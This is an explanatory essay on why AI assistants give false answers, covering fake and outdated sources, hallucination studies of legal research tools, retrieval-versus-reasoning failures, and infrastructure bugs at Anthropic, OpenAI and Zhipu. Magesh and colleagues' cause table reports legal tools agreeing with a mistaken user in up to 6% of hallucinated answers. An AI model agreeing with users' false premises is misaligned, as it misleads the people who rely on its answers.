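Publishing a correction adds a true document to the web but probably leaves the assistant's neural network unchanged for at least a few days. If a wrong answer then becomes right and cites the correction, the lack of a true document very likely helped cause the error, and search fixed it by finding the correction. An answer that improves without citing Full Fact is harder to interpret, because another outlet may have debunked the claim in the same week or the developer may have updated the assistant.

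Some answers also change for no visible reason. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found a handful of clear failures to answer consistently. Anyone who repeats only the questions an assistant got wrong will therefore see some improvement by chance. A stronger test would be to ask each question many times on each occasion and delay the corrections for a random half of the claims, to see how many of those answers improve without them.

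Some answers stayed wrong, so a true document on the web isn't always enough to correct an assistant. Either the search missed the correction, or the network received it and still repeated the false claim. To find out which, Full Fact would need to see the passages the search supplied.

A correction can even become the source of an error, because it has to state the claim it debunks. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) describes how Amazon's voice assistant presented debunked claims as facts and credited them to the organizations that had debunked them. After Full Fact's first report, Alexa stopped making the errors the charity had listed, but it made similar ones when asked about other claims. Alexa misused accurate documents, as legal research tools can also do.

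### Outdated pages and company manuals

A true document can also become misleading as it ages. In a BBC-led study of how assistants handle news, Copilot responded to a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. According to Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025), its source was a BBC article from 2006. Deleting the article would have prevented the error, but news archives are supposed to keep old articles, and readers can check the date.

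In the same study, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* notes that Copilot did so while giving the correct date of Francis's death. A more recent page might not have helped Copilot, since it already had the date of death and failed to infer that Francis was no longer pope.

Chatbots made similar errors about public rules when answering Full Fact's daily questions. They sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A company whose policies vary by date and country can expect the same kinds of error. However, none of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions.

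Support for the more specific claim that outdated or contradictory company documentation causes many false answers comes mainly from vendors and technical writers, such as Langlois and the Content Wrangler. The claim is plausible, and a company could test it cheaply by asking its assistant the same questions many times, correcting only the relevant pages, and asking again.

The nearest independent test used political claims instead of manuals. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated. The models still struggled when they could reason at length or search the web. The researchers then built a database of PolitiFact article summaries and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. The best setup's score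 rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on macro F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones.

The researchers conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning. The documents clearly mattered, since the same models were tested with and without them. But PolitiFact had also supplied the correct verdicts, so the summaries would often have contained the answer. The database also had no hoaxes or outdated pages, so the models did not have to decide which documents to believe. They performed much worse on the open web, where they did have to decide.

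### The false document and the failure to reject it

The false answers about bixonimania arose both because the fake papers existed and because the assistants failed to reject them. A careful reader would have stopped believing in the disease after reading the thanks to Starfleet Academy. The error would not have happened if the papers had been removed or if the assistants had judged them properly.

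The search step, rather than the network, may be responsible for the failure to judge a source. The search might have supplied only a fragment of the paper, with the symptoms but without the acknowledgements that reveal the joke. Researchers could check this by pasting a whole planted paper into the model's input, with search off, and asking about the symptoms again. If the answer now included a warning that the paper was fake, the cause was probably the way the search had cut it up. If the answer still recommended an eye examination for bixonimania, the cause would be the network or its training.

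People don't always read carefully either. An article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the fake papers, and the journal retracted the article in March 2026. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* treats the episode as a lesson in why people trust the wrong sources.

Many false documents contain no clue as obvious as a mention of Starfleet Academy. In NewsGuard's monthly audit for June 2025, the false claim that chatbots repeated most widely was that China had sent a military plane into Iran (NewsGuard, 2025). Reputable newspapers had carried the story, so a careful reader might have believed it too. Most of that error came from the false reports, and the best an assistant could have done was to say that nobody had confirmed the story.

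Removing false documents works for a single hoax, and Tangermann notes that both bixonimania papers are now offline. It is hopeless against millions of Pravda articles, so assistants need to get better at judging what they find. Recent results suggest that they can. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports on 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. One falsehood was that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

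The same false pages were online for every product in the test, so they alone can't explain why some products did better than others. The chatbots may have had stronger models, found better pages or followed more cautious instructions. To separate these explanations, testers would have to give each model the same pages and instructions.

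## Legal research tools: false answers despite correct documents

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate American legal research, sell AI assistants that search databases of court decisions before they answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Court decisions are far more reliable sources than the bixonimania papers, so if false documents were the main cause of false answers, these assistants should rarely give any.

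### The Stanford study

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), mostly from Stanford, tested this in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly before the trial so that nobody could suspect them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty of the questions were general research questions, some from bar exam courses. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

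The researchers ran the questions on Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in May 2024. They graded every response by hand. A response counted as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without a citation.

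| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | about 21% | about 44% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the third row only because it left so many questions without a full answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a false claim.

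GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal research tools. This suggests that search helps, but the comparison is imperfect because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages guessing, and because only Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4.

The tools occasionally invented material, such as a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, but most of the errors Magesh and colleagues describe are distorted answers about real cases. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. U.S.*, a case about repaying fraudulent loans. It also reported that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read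 the case to notice them. LexisNexis's slogan can be true in the narrow sense that its links lead to real documents.

### Newer products

The legal technology site LLRX, in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises caution in applying these figures today. LexisNexis released a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August 2025. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) adds that in *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. One brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the lawyer may have introduced some of the errors.

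In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published a larger test, *VLAIR*, which put 200 questions about US law to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's own press release, on Business Wire, puts its accuracy at 80% and the lawyers' at 71%. Vals counted a response as accurate only if no part of it was incorrect, so Alexi still fell short on about one question in five. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were all missing, so the test can't show whether LexisNexis and Westlaw have fixed the faults they had in 2024.

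### Where the right answer gets lost

A false answer from a good database can arise in the search, in the selection of passages, or in the network's reading of them.

**The search misses the right document.** Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns people who commit a crime under a mistake of fact while doing something immoral. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different legal term that sounds similar. The database may well have held a good explanation, but the network never received it.

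A retrieval system can find the right documents and still give a false answer if it discards a necessary passage before the model sees it. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a typical retrieval system and collected its mistakes. They asked it which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer sentence. The search found passages giving both defendants' sentences, but a second program, which ranks the passages and discards the weakest, dropped the one about Price. The model answered that Torres's four years were longer, even though it noted that the text did not give Price's sentence. Price had received eight years.

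**The model misreads a sufficient passage.** *Bragg v. Linden Research* was a dispute over virtual property in the online game Second Life. Westlaw's tool stated that the court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created. The tool cited the right passage from the right case, but it attributed to the court an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

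Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinated answers by contributing cause. One answer can have several, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply (wrong court or place, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
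| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

This evidence suggests that LexisNexis would have gained most from better search, and Westlaw from a model that interprets retrieved documents more accurately, although both companies sold the same kind of product.

The split is approximate because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which fragments the model received. When they asked Lexis+ AI about a deadline in bankruptcy court, it cited a case about deadlines in tax court. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the fragment lacked the detail that showed the case did not apply or the model ignored that detail.

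### The sufficient-context test

Researchers who run the system themselves can see the fragments. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, a study largely from Google, used this to separate errors that begin with the retrieved text from errors in using it:

1. Take a question and the exact text that the search supplied.
2. Judge whether the text contains enough information for a definite answer. If it does, the context is sufficient.
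3. Grade the model's reply as right, wrong or an abstention.
4. Compare the replies to questions with sufficient and insufficient context.

A text must do more than cover the right subject to count as sufficient context. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the text says "Ali lives in Paris", the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

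The judge in the second step does not need the right answer, so developers can use the test on live questions. But text containing a false answer also counts as sufficient. The fake papers about bixonimania would pass, and developers would then attribute to the model an error that began in the papers.

Joren and colleagues tested five models on 115 difficult questions. People had judged the context sufficient to answer 63 of them and insufficient for the other 52.

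| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
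| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the text was insufficient, the models answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time and abstained 50% to 73% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never answered wrongly when the text was sufficient, but did so more than a third of the time when it wasn't. Better search or abstaining more often would therefore have prevented most of its errors, whereas Gemma would also have had to interpret the text more accurately. With so few questions, one answer shifts a figure by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

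Joren and colleagues also used three larger benchmarks, on which Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether the text was sufficient to answer each question. It had agreed with the human judgments 93% of the time. The models often answered correctly even when the text was insufficient, and the strongest did so 35% to 62% of the time. Sometimes a model had learned the answer in training, and some questions needed only a yes or a no, so a right answer is poor evidence that the search worked.

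Retrieval can also make a model less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the extra answers were right, but Joren and colleagues suspect that any retrieved text raises a model's confidence, even text that doesn't answer the question.

They tried combining the judgment of whether the documents were sufficient with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the answers that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models then gave, the share that were right rose by 2–10%. They also fine-tuned a small Mistral model on examples in which a fifth of the answers read "I don't know". On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this raised wrong answers from 59.4% to about 75%. The other four-fifths of the examples still taught the model to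 answer, much as fine-tuning on correct answers did in the experiments on rewards for guessing.

### Search against model in 2026

All of those models date from 2024. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, tested newer ones on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They paired each of three search models with each of two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept the rest of the software the same.

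Changing the search model improved accuracy far more than changing the language model. Replacing OpenAI's search model with one called Kanon 2 raised the share of correct answers from 76.5% to 94.0%, averaged over both language models. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it only from 80.7% to 82.3%. Butler and Butler conclude that search limits how well many legal tools can perform.

There are reasons to discount this finding somewhat. Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2. They worded the questions to resemble the relevant passages as little as possible, which makes search harder than it might be in practice. They also compared two language models of similar strength, and including a weak one would have made the choice of model look more important.

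Their most useful result is how often answers made claims that the retrieved text did not support. GPT-5.2 did this in 3% of its answers with the Kanon 2 search model, but in 13% with OpenAI's and 18% with Google's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 5%, 4% and 8%. Poor search therefore increased unsupported claims much more in GPT-5.2 than in Gemini. Either a better search model or a different language model would have prevented many of GPT-5.2's errors, so both the search and GPT-5.2 caused them.

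In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) paired four language models of very different strengths with two kinds of search and asked 317 questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8.3%, for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, to 48.3%, for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a search that matches by meaning.

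No single kind of search was best for every model. On data protection law, GPT-5 did better with keyword search (20.1% against 36.2%), while the older GPT-4 did better with search by meaning (20.1% against 30.9%). Tuning the search for one model could therefore make the next one perform worse. Das and colleagues conclude that improving the search alone is unlikely to be enough.

The paper's exact rates need some care, because its two counts can't both measure what it describes. The stricter count is supposed to include only claims that the evidence contradicts, so it should never exceed the broader one. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the broad rate is 8.3%.

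Das and colleagues found that questions with a false premise were often among the hardest. One was how European law requires companies to file their assessments in a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did. The commercial tools of 2024 had done best on such questions, partly because Magesh and colleagues graded a refusal as correct on them if the tool said it had found no relevant sources.

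### Failing with the answer in hand

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, March 2026) ruled out search errors by giving four small models a passage containing the answer for each of 756 questions. With the passage, the largest model, which has seven billion parameters, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without it. It also gave wrong answers to 41.6% of the questions it had previously got right, apparently because the added text distracted it.

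This result is less damning than it sounds because the passage only had to include the words of the answer. If the answer was 1963, a passage that mentioned that year for some other reason might have qualified. When Joren and colleagues tried the same shortcut, it agreed with human judgments of sufficiency 81% of the time, so some of Pandey's passages were probably insufficient. Pandey also required an exact match with the expected answer. Accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Of the largest model's failures, 24% were refusals, which are unhelpful but not false.

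*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) also reports that models often answer wrongly when the retrieved text contains the answer. On the MuSiQue question set, the text contained the answer for 77.2% of the questions, but a model with eight billion parameters got only 23.6% of all the questions right. Under a stricter test, which counted the text as adequate only if it also mentioned everything needed to work out the answer, reasoning failures still outnumbered search failures in five of six comparisons. A model with 70 billion parameters and a more structured prompt got 53.2% right when the text contained the answer, and 83.9% on an easier set of questions. Larger models and better prompts therefore reduce the problem, and a company that runs a small model to save money should expect more misreading.

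In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (May 2026), Guo, Lin and colleagues examined how such errors arise inside a Llama model with eight billion parameters. They replaced parts of the network with simpler substitutes that they could interpret, then calculated how much each token influenced later ones on the way to the answer. This gave them a map of the route that the evidence takes through the network's layers. They made 1,000 maps for each of three sets of questions, half from right answers and half from wrong ones.

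The evidence influenced right answers through longer chains than wrong ones and through more tokens, with more activity in the middle layers, where the network combines information from different places. In wrong answers, a few tokens dominated and the early layers contributed more. Guo and colleagues then supplied passages that mixed useful evidence with distractions. When the model failed, it tended to rely on text that superficially resembled the question, while the question itself had less influence on the answer.

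The first comparison doesn't establish a cause, because the right and wrong answers came from different questions, and harder questions may produce different maps. The search may also have missed the evidence in some of the wrong cases, in which case the network could not have lost it. Strengthening the question's influence inside the network reduced the errors, which is better evidence of a cause.

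### Air Canada's correct web page

Chatbots outside legal research can also contradict a correct document. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. It linked to the airline's page on bereavement fares, which stated that the discount did not apply to trips already taken. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt could have read the correct page. The British Columbia tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, and it ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

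The cause of this false answer is unknown, although people often cite it as an AI hallucination. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. If the chatbot was an older kind that gives prepared replies, an employee may have written the false answer, in which case the source of the error was a false document. Either way, publishing the correct policy did not prevent the false answer, because nothing ensured that the chatbot's answers matched the page.

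### What better documents can fix

Ask Practical Law AI is the closest thing to a fair test of whether good documentation cures hallucination. It searched only a library of guides that more than 650 lawyers write and maintain for Thomson Reuters, which is better documentation than almost any company has. Yet nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Asked when courts apply the "undue burden" test to abortion laws, it described the test as current law. The Supreme Court had abolished the test in 2022, and all three guides that the tool cited discuss the change, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

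Accurate pages still matter, as the PolitiFact experiment showed, and the way a page is written can make it easier to find. Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search missed the best passage, which explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, because it did not name the Philippines. Repeating the name would probably have helped. In another case, the software had cut off the sentence that contained the answer, and dividing the text at natural breaks would probably have prevented this. These examples support Langlois's claim that badly organized pages can make search fail, though they don't show how often this happens.

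Errors of reasoning are harder to fix by editing the documents. They contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool. The judgment in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, for example, was already clear about who had made the announcement. A company could try rewording a manual that its assistant keeps misreading, but a legal publisher cannot change a court's words.

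## Claude's faults of 2025 and 2026: errors in the surrounding software

The legal research tools made errors partly because their software searched badly. Software can also spoil an answer even when no search is involved, by sending the question to the wrong server, picking the wrong word from the network's output or deleting part of the conversation. Anthropic has described two series of such faults in Claude, one in 2025 and one in 2026, and attributes both to the surrounding software rather than to the trained weights, the numbers that store what the network has learned.

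### Three bugs in August 2025

Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run its models:

| Bug | Models | Dates | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, longer on some platforms | Worse answers, often several in a row |
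| Misconfigured chips | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | The same |
| Compiler fault in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to 4 September | Answers that might be fine on one attempt and bad on the next |
| | Possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August to 12 September for Opus 3 | The same |

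The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model able to read a million tokens at once. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to the way engineers spread requests across servers unexpectedly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. One user could therefore get several poor answers in a row while a colleague noticed nothing. The problem was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud, where it peaked at 0.18% of requests, and it affected almost no one using Google's. Anthropic does not explain why the servers handled short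 requests badly or how much worse the answers were.

The second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English sentence. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes the first notice, in which Anthropic said the problem in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. He found the admission notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

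### How intact weights produce wrong text

The third bug shows most clearly how an assistant can give a wrong answer when its network has favored the right one. Consider again the shop that accepts returns for 30 days, with invented probabilities:

1. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token. It gives "30" a probability of 95%, "60" 3%, "14" 1.5% and everything else 0.5%.
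2. The software discards the unlikely tokens. It keeps the most probable ones until their total reaches a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. With a threshold of 99%, it keeps "30", "60" and "14".
3. The software picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities. It nearly always picks "30".

The bug could remove the most probable token in the second step. Without "30", the software can choose only between "60" and "14", and it picks "60" two times out of three. The network then reads "60" as part of its own answer, and may tell a customer who bought boots six weeks ago that they have 18 days left to return them. The second bug had a similar effect, but it promoted a bad token instead of removing a good one.

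Anthropic's models are too large for a single chip, so tens of chips share the work, and the software has to combine their results to find the most probable tokens. The models calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chips, converted some steps to the more precise 32-bit format. Steps that should have produced the same most probable token sometimes produced different ones, and the correct token dropped out.

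Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. Because of a compiler bug, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration and how many requests the chips were processing together. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

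The refund example is hypothetical. Anthropic gives examples of stray characters and broken code, but none of false facts. But users would notice a Thai word in an English sentence much more readily than a wrong number, so they would probably fail to report many of the false facts that such a bug produced.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. *Model output quality* (2025), a collection of its status notices, shows that the diagnosis was still changing in September. On 9 September the company announced that it had fixed two bugs but was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it found that the second bug had also affected Opus 3. Anthropic published a full account of three bugs on 17 September.

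The bugs overlapped, and for about a week Sonnet 4 may have had all three. Fixing one would not have ended the complaints, which made it harder to tell whether the fix had worked. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own adjustments, so symptoms differed between platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility of using different chips was worth the problems for customers.

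Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests would also have made it hard to detect. If 0.8% of the questions in a 1,000-question test go to the wrong servers and all eight answers are wrong, the score falls by less than one percentage point, which is about as much as it can vary by chance between runs. Anthropic has since promised to test continuously on its live servers, where the routing error occurred.

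The software developer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ also quotes, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test could check that the most probable token stays on the list, without grading whole answers. It might still have missed this bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on the number of requests and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

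Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. The complaints looked like the usual mix of good and bad experiences. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routing change, because such changes are routine.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

A second wave of complaints began in March 2026, but this time the chips and servers were working normally. On 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

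| Change | In force | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse programming |

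Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering Claude's default reasoning setting from high to medium because at high Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to freeze. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality at medium. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. After further complaints, Anthropic made high the default again.

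The second change contained a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that during a long task it can see why it made each edit. To reduce the cost of resuming an old session, engineers decided to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of its reasons. If a user then asked why it had changed a file, it would have had to guess and could easily have given a false answer, although Anthropic reports no such case.

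The faulty code passed several human and AI reviews, as well as automated tests. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later used two of its models to review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

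The third change was a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each did, and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. This is good evidence that one line of text can make the same network perform worse, though the measured effect was small.

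As in 2025, overlapping faults caused confusion. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the program and which features they used. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of silently degrading its product for seven weeks while users assumed that they were at fault. The word "silently" is unfair as a description of the first change, which Anthropic had explained in a message inside the program, but users could not have known about the deletion bug.

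### The API as a natural control

Claude Code assembles the instructions, the conversation and the settings, and sends them to a model through the Claude API, the programming interface that outside developers also use. Anthropic reports that the API was unaffected in spring 2026. If the model's weights had deteriorated, or the servers had failed as they did in 2025, developers using the API would have had the same trouble. The fault therefore had to be in what Claude Code was sending. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, likewise concluded that the models did not cause the problem.

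The API served as a natural control because its users had the same model and servers as Claude Code's users, but not the three changes. The comparison is weaker than an experiment because developers who use the API directly bring different tasks, and Anthropic did not publish the measurements that led it to conclude that the API was unaffected. The stronger evidence is that Anthropic could identify each change, explain how it would produce the symptoms, and reverse it.

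The same comparison would have been misleading in 2025, when the bugs affected the API as well. A developer who got bad answers from both Claude Code and the API might have concluded that the model had become worse, when the fault was in the servers that both used. A comparison with Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms would have been useful, because the second and third bugs did not affect those platforms.

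### Routing and memory faults at other companies

OpenAI had a routing failure when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models. A router sent harder questions to the models that reasoned for longer (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router had broken for part of a day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber".

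A router can affect factual accuracy because models in the same family can differ greatly in factual knowledge, as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. But Altman gave no figures for the damage, and a one-day fault was a convenient explanation for a launch that had disappointed many users. OpenAI also promised to make it clearer which model was answering, according to the statement reproduced in Willison (2025).

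Companies also reroute requests on purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a 2026 help page for developers, says that requests resembling risky cybersecurity work may go to the older GPT-5.2. At the time, only a test version of OpenAI's Codex program showed users a notice when this happened, and OpenAI planned to add notices to its other programs within days. Until then, a user might have compared two answers without knowing that they came from different models.

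Many users also complained about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, in autumn 2025, but the investigation was less conclusive than Anthropic's. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) writes that the Codex team found no single large fault. The team found that some older chips performed slightly worse and removed them. It also found a bug in choosing tokens that, in less than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages mid-sentence, for example from English to Korean while explaining code.

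When a conversation nearly fills the space available, Codex has the model summarize it, deletes the original and continues from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose, which was the finding most relevant to distorted answers. After several rounds the model was working from summaries of summaries, which the team has since tried to prevent. Tibo also reports that some changes were harmless, including two months of edits to the prompt and two extra line breaks in each request.

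The investigation was not exhaustive. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the outside developer johnzfitch, describes a software fault that had been in Codex since 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings. In January 2026 the developer reported the fault, along with a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI had a fault that appeared only when its servers were busy. Users of its GLM-5 models saw garbled text, repetition and rare characters during programming tasks, but the company's engineers could not reproduce these errors in ordinary tests. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's own account, they reproduced the errors only after imitating the live system and increasing the load, and even then in only 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

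The main cause was a conflict over memory. While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that the network does not have to recalculate them for each new token. When a request ended early, the software could give that request's memory to another request before the old data had finished arriving. The network then worked from corrupted results, although its weights and the user's question were intact. Stricter timing cut the rate of faulty output from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. Cloudflare, which runs GLM and other models for its customers, has added a check on this kind of shared memory. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that the check reduces speed by less than 1%.

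Later incidents in 2026 are harder to use as evidence, because companies use "degraded performance" to describe different problems. Anthropic's notice *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (27 November 2026) concerns requests that failed with an error rather than returning a false answer. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (27 October 2026) sounds more like a loss of quality, but the first notice gave neither symptoms nor a cause.

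### How much everyday fabrication these faults explain

These cases show that system architecture can make answers worse without any change to the network, but the known faults are too rare to explain most everyday fabrication. The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for most of August. Even if all of those requests had produced false answers, the overall rate of false answers would have risen by less than one percentage point. Small models make far more errors than that on factual questions, as Wei and colleagues found, and those errors can be explained without a comparable fault.

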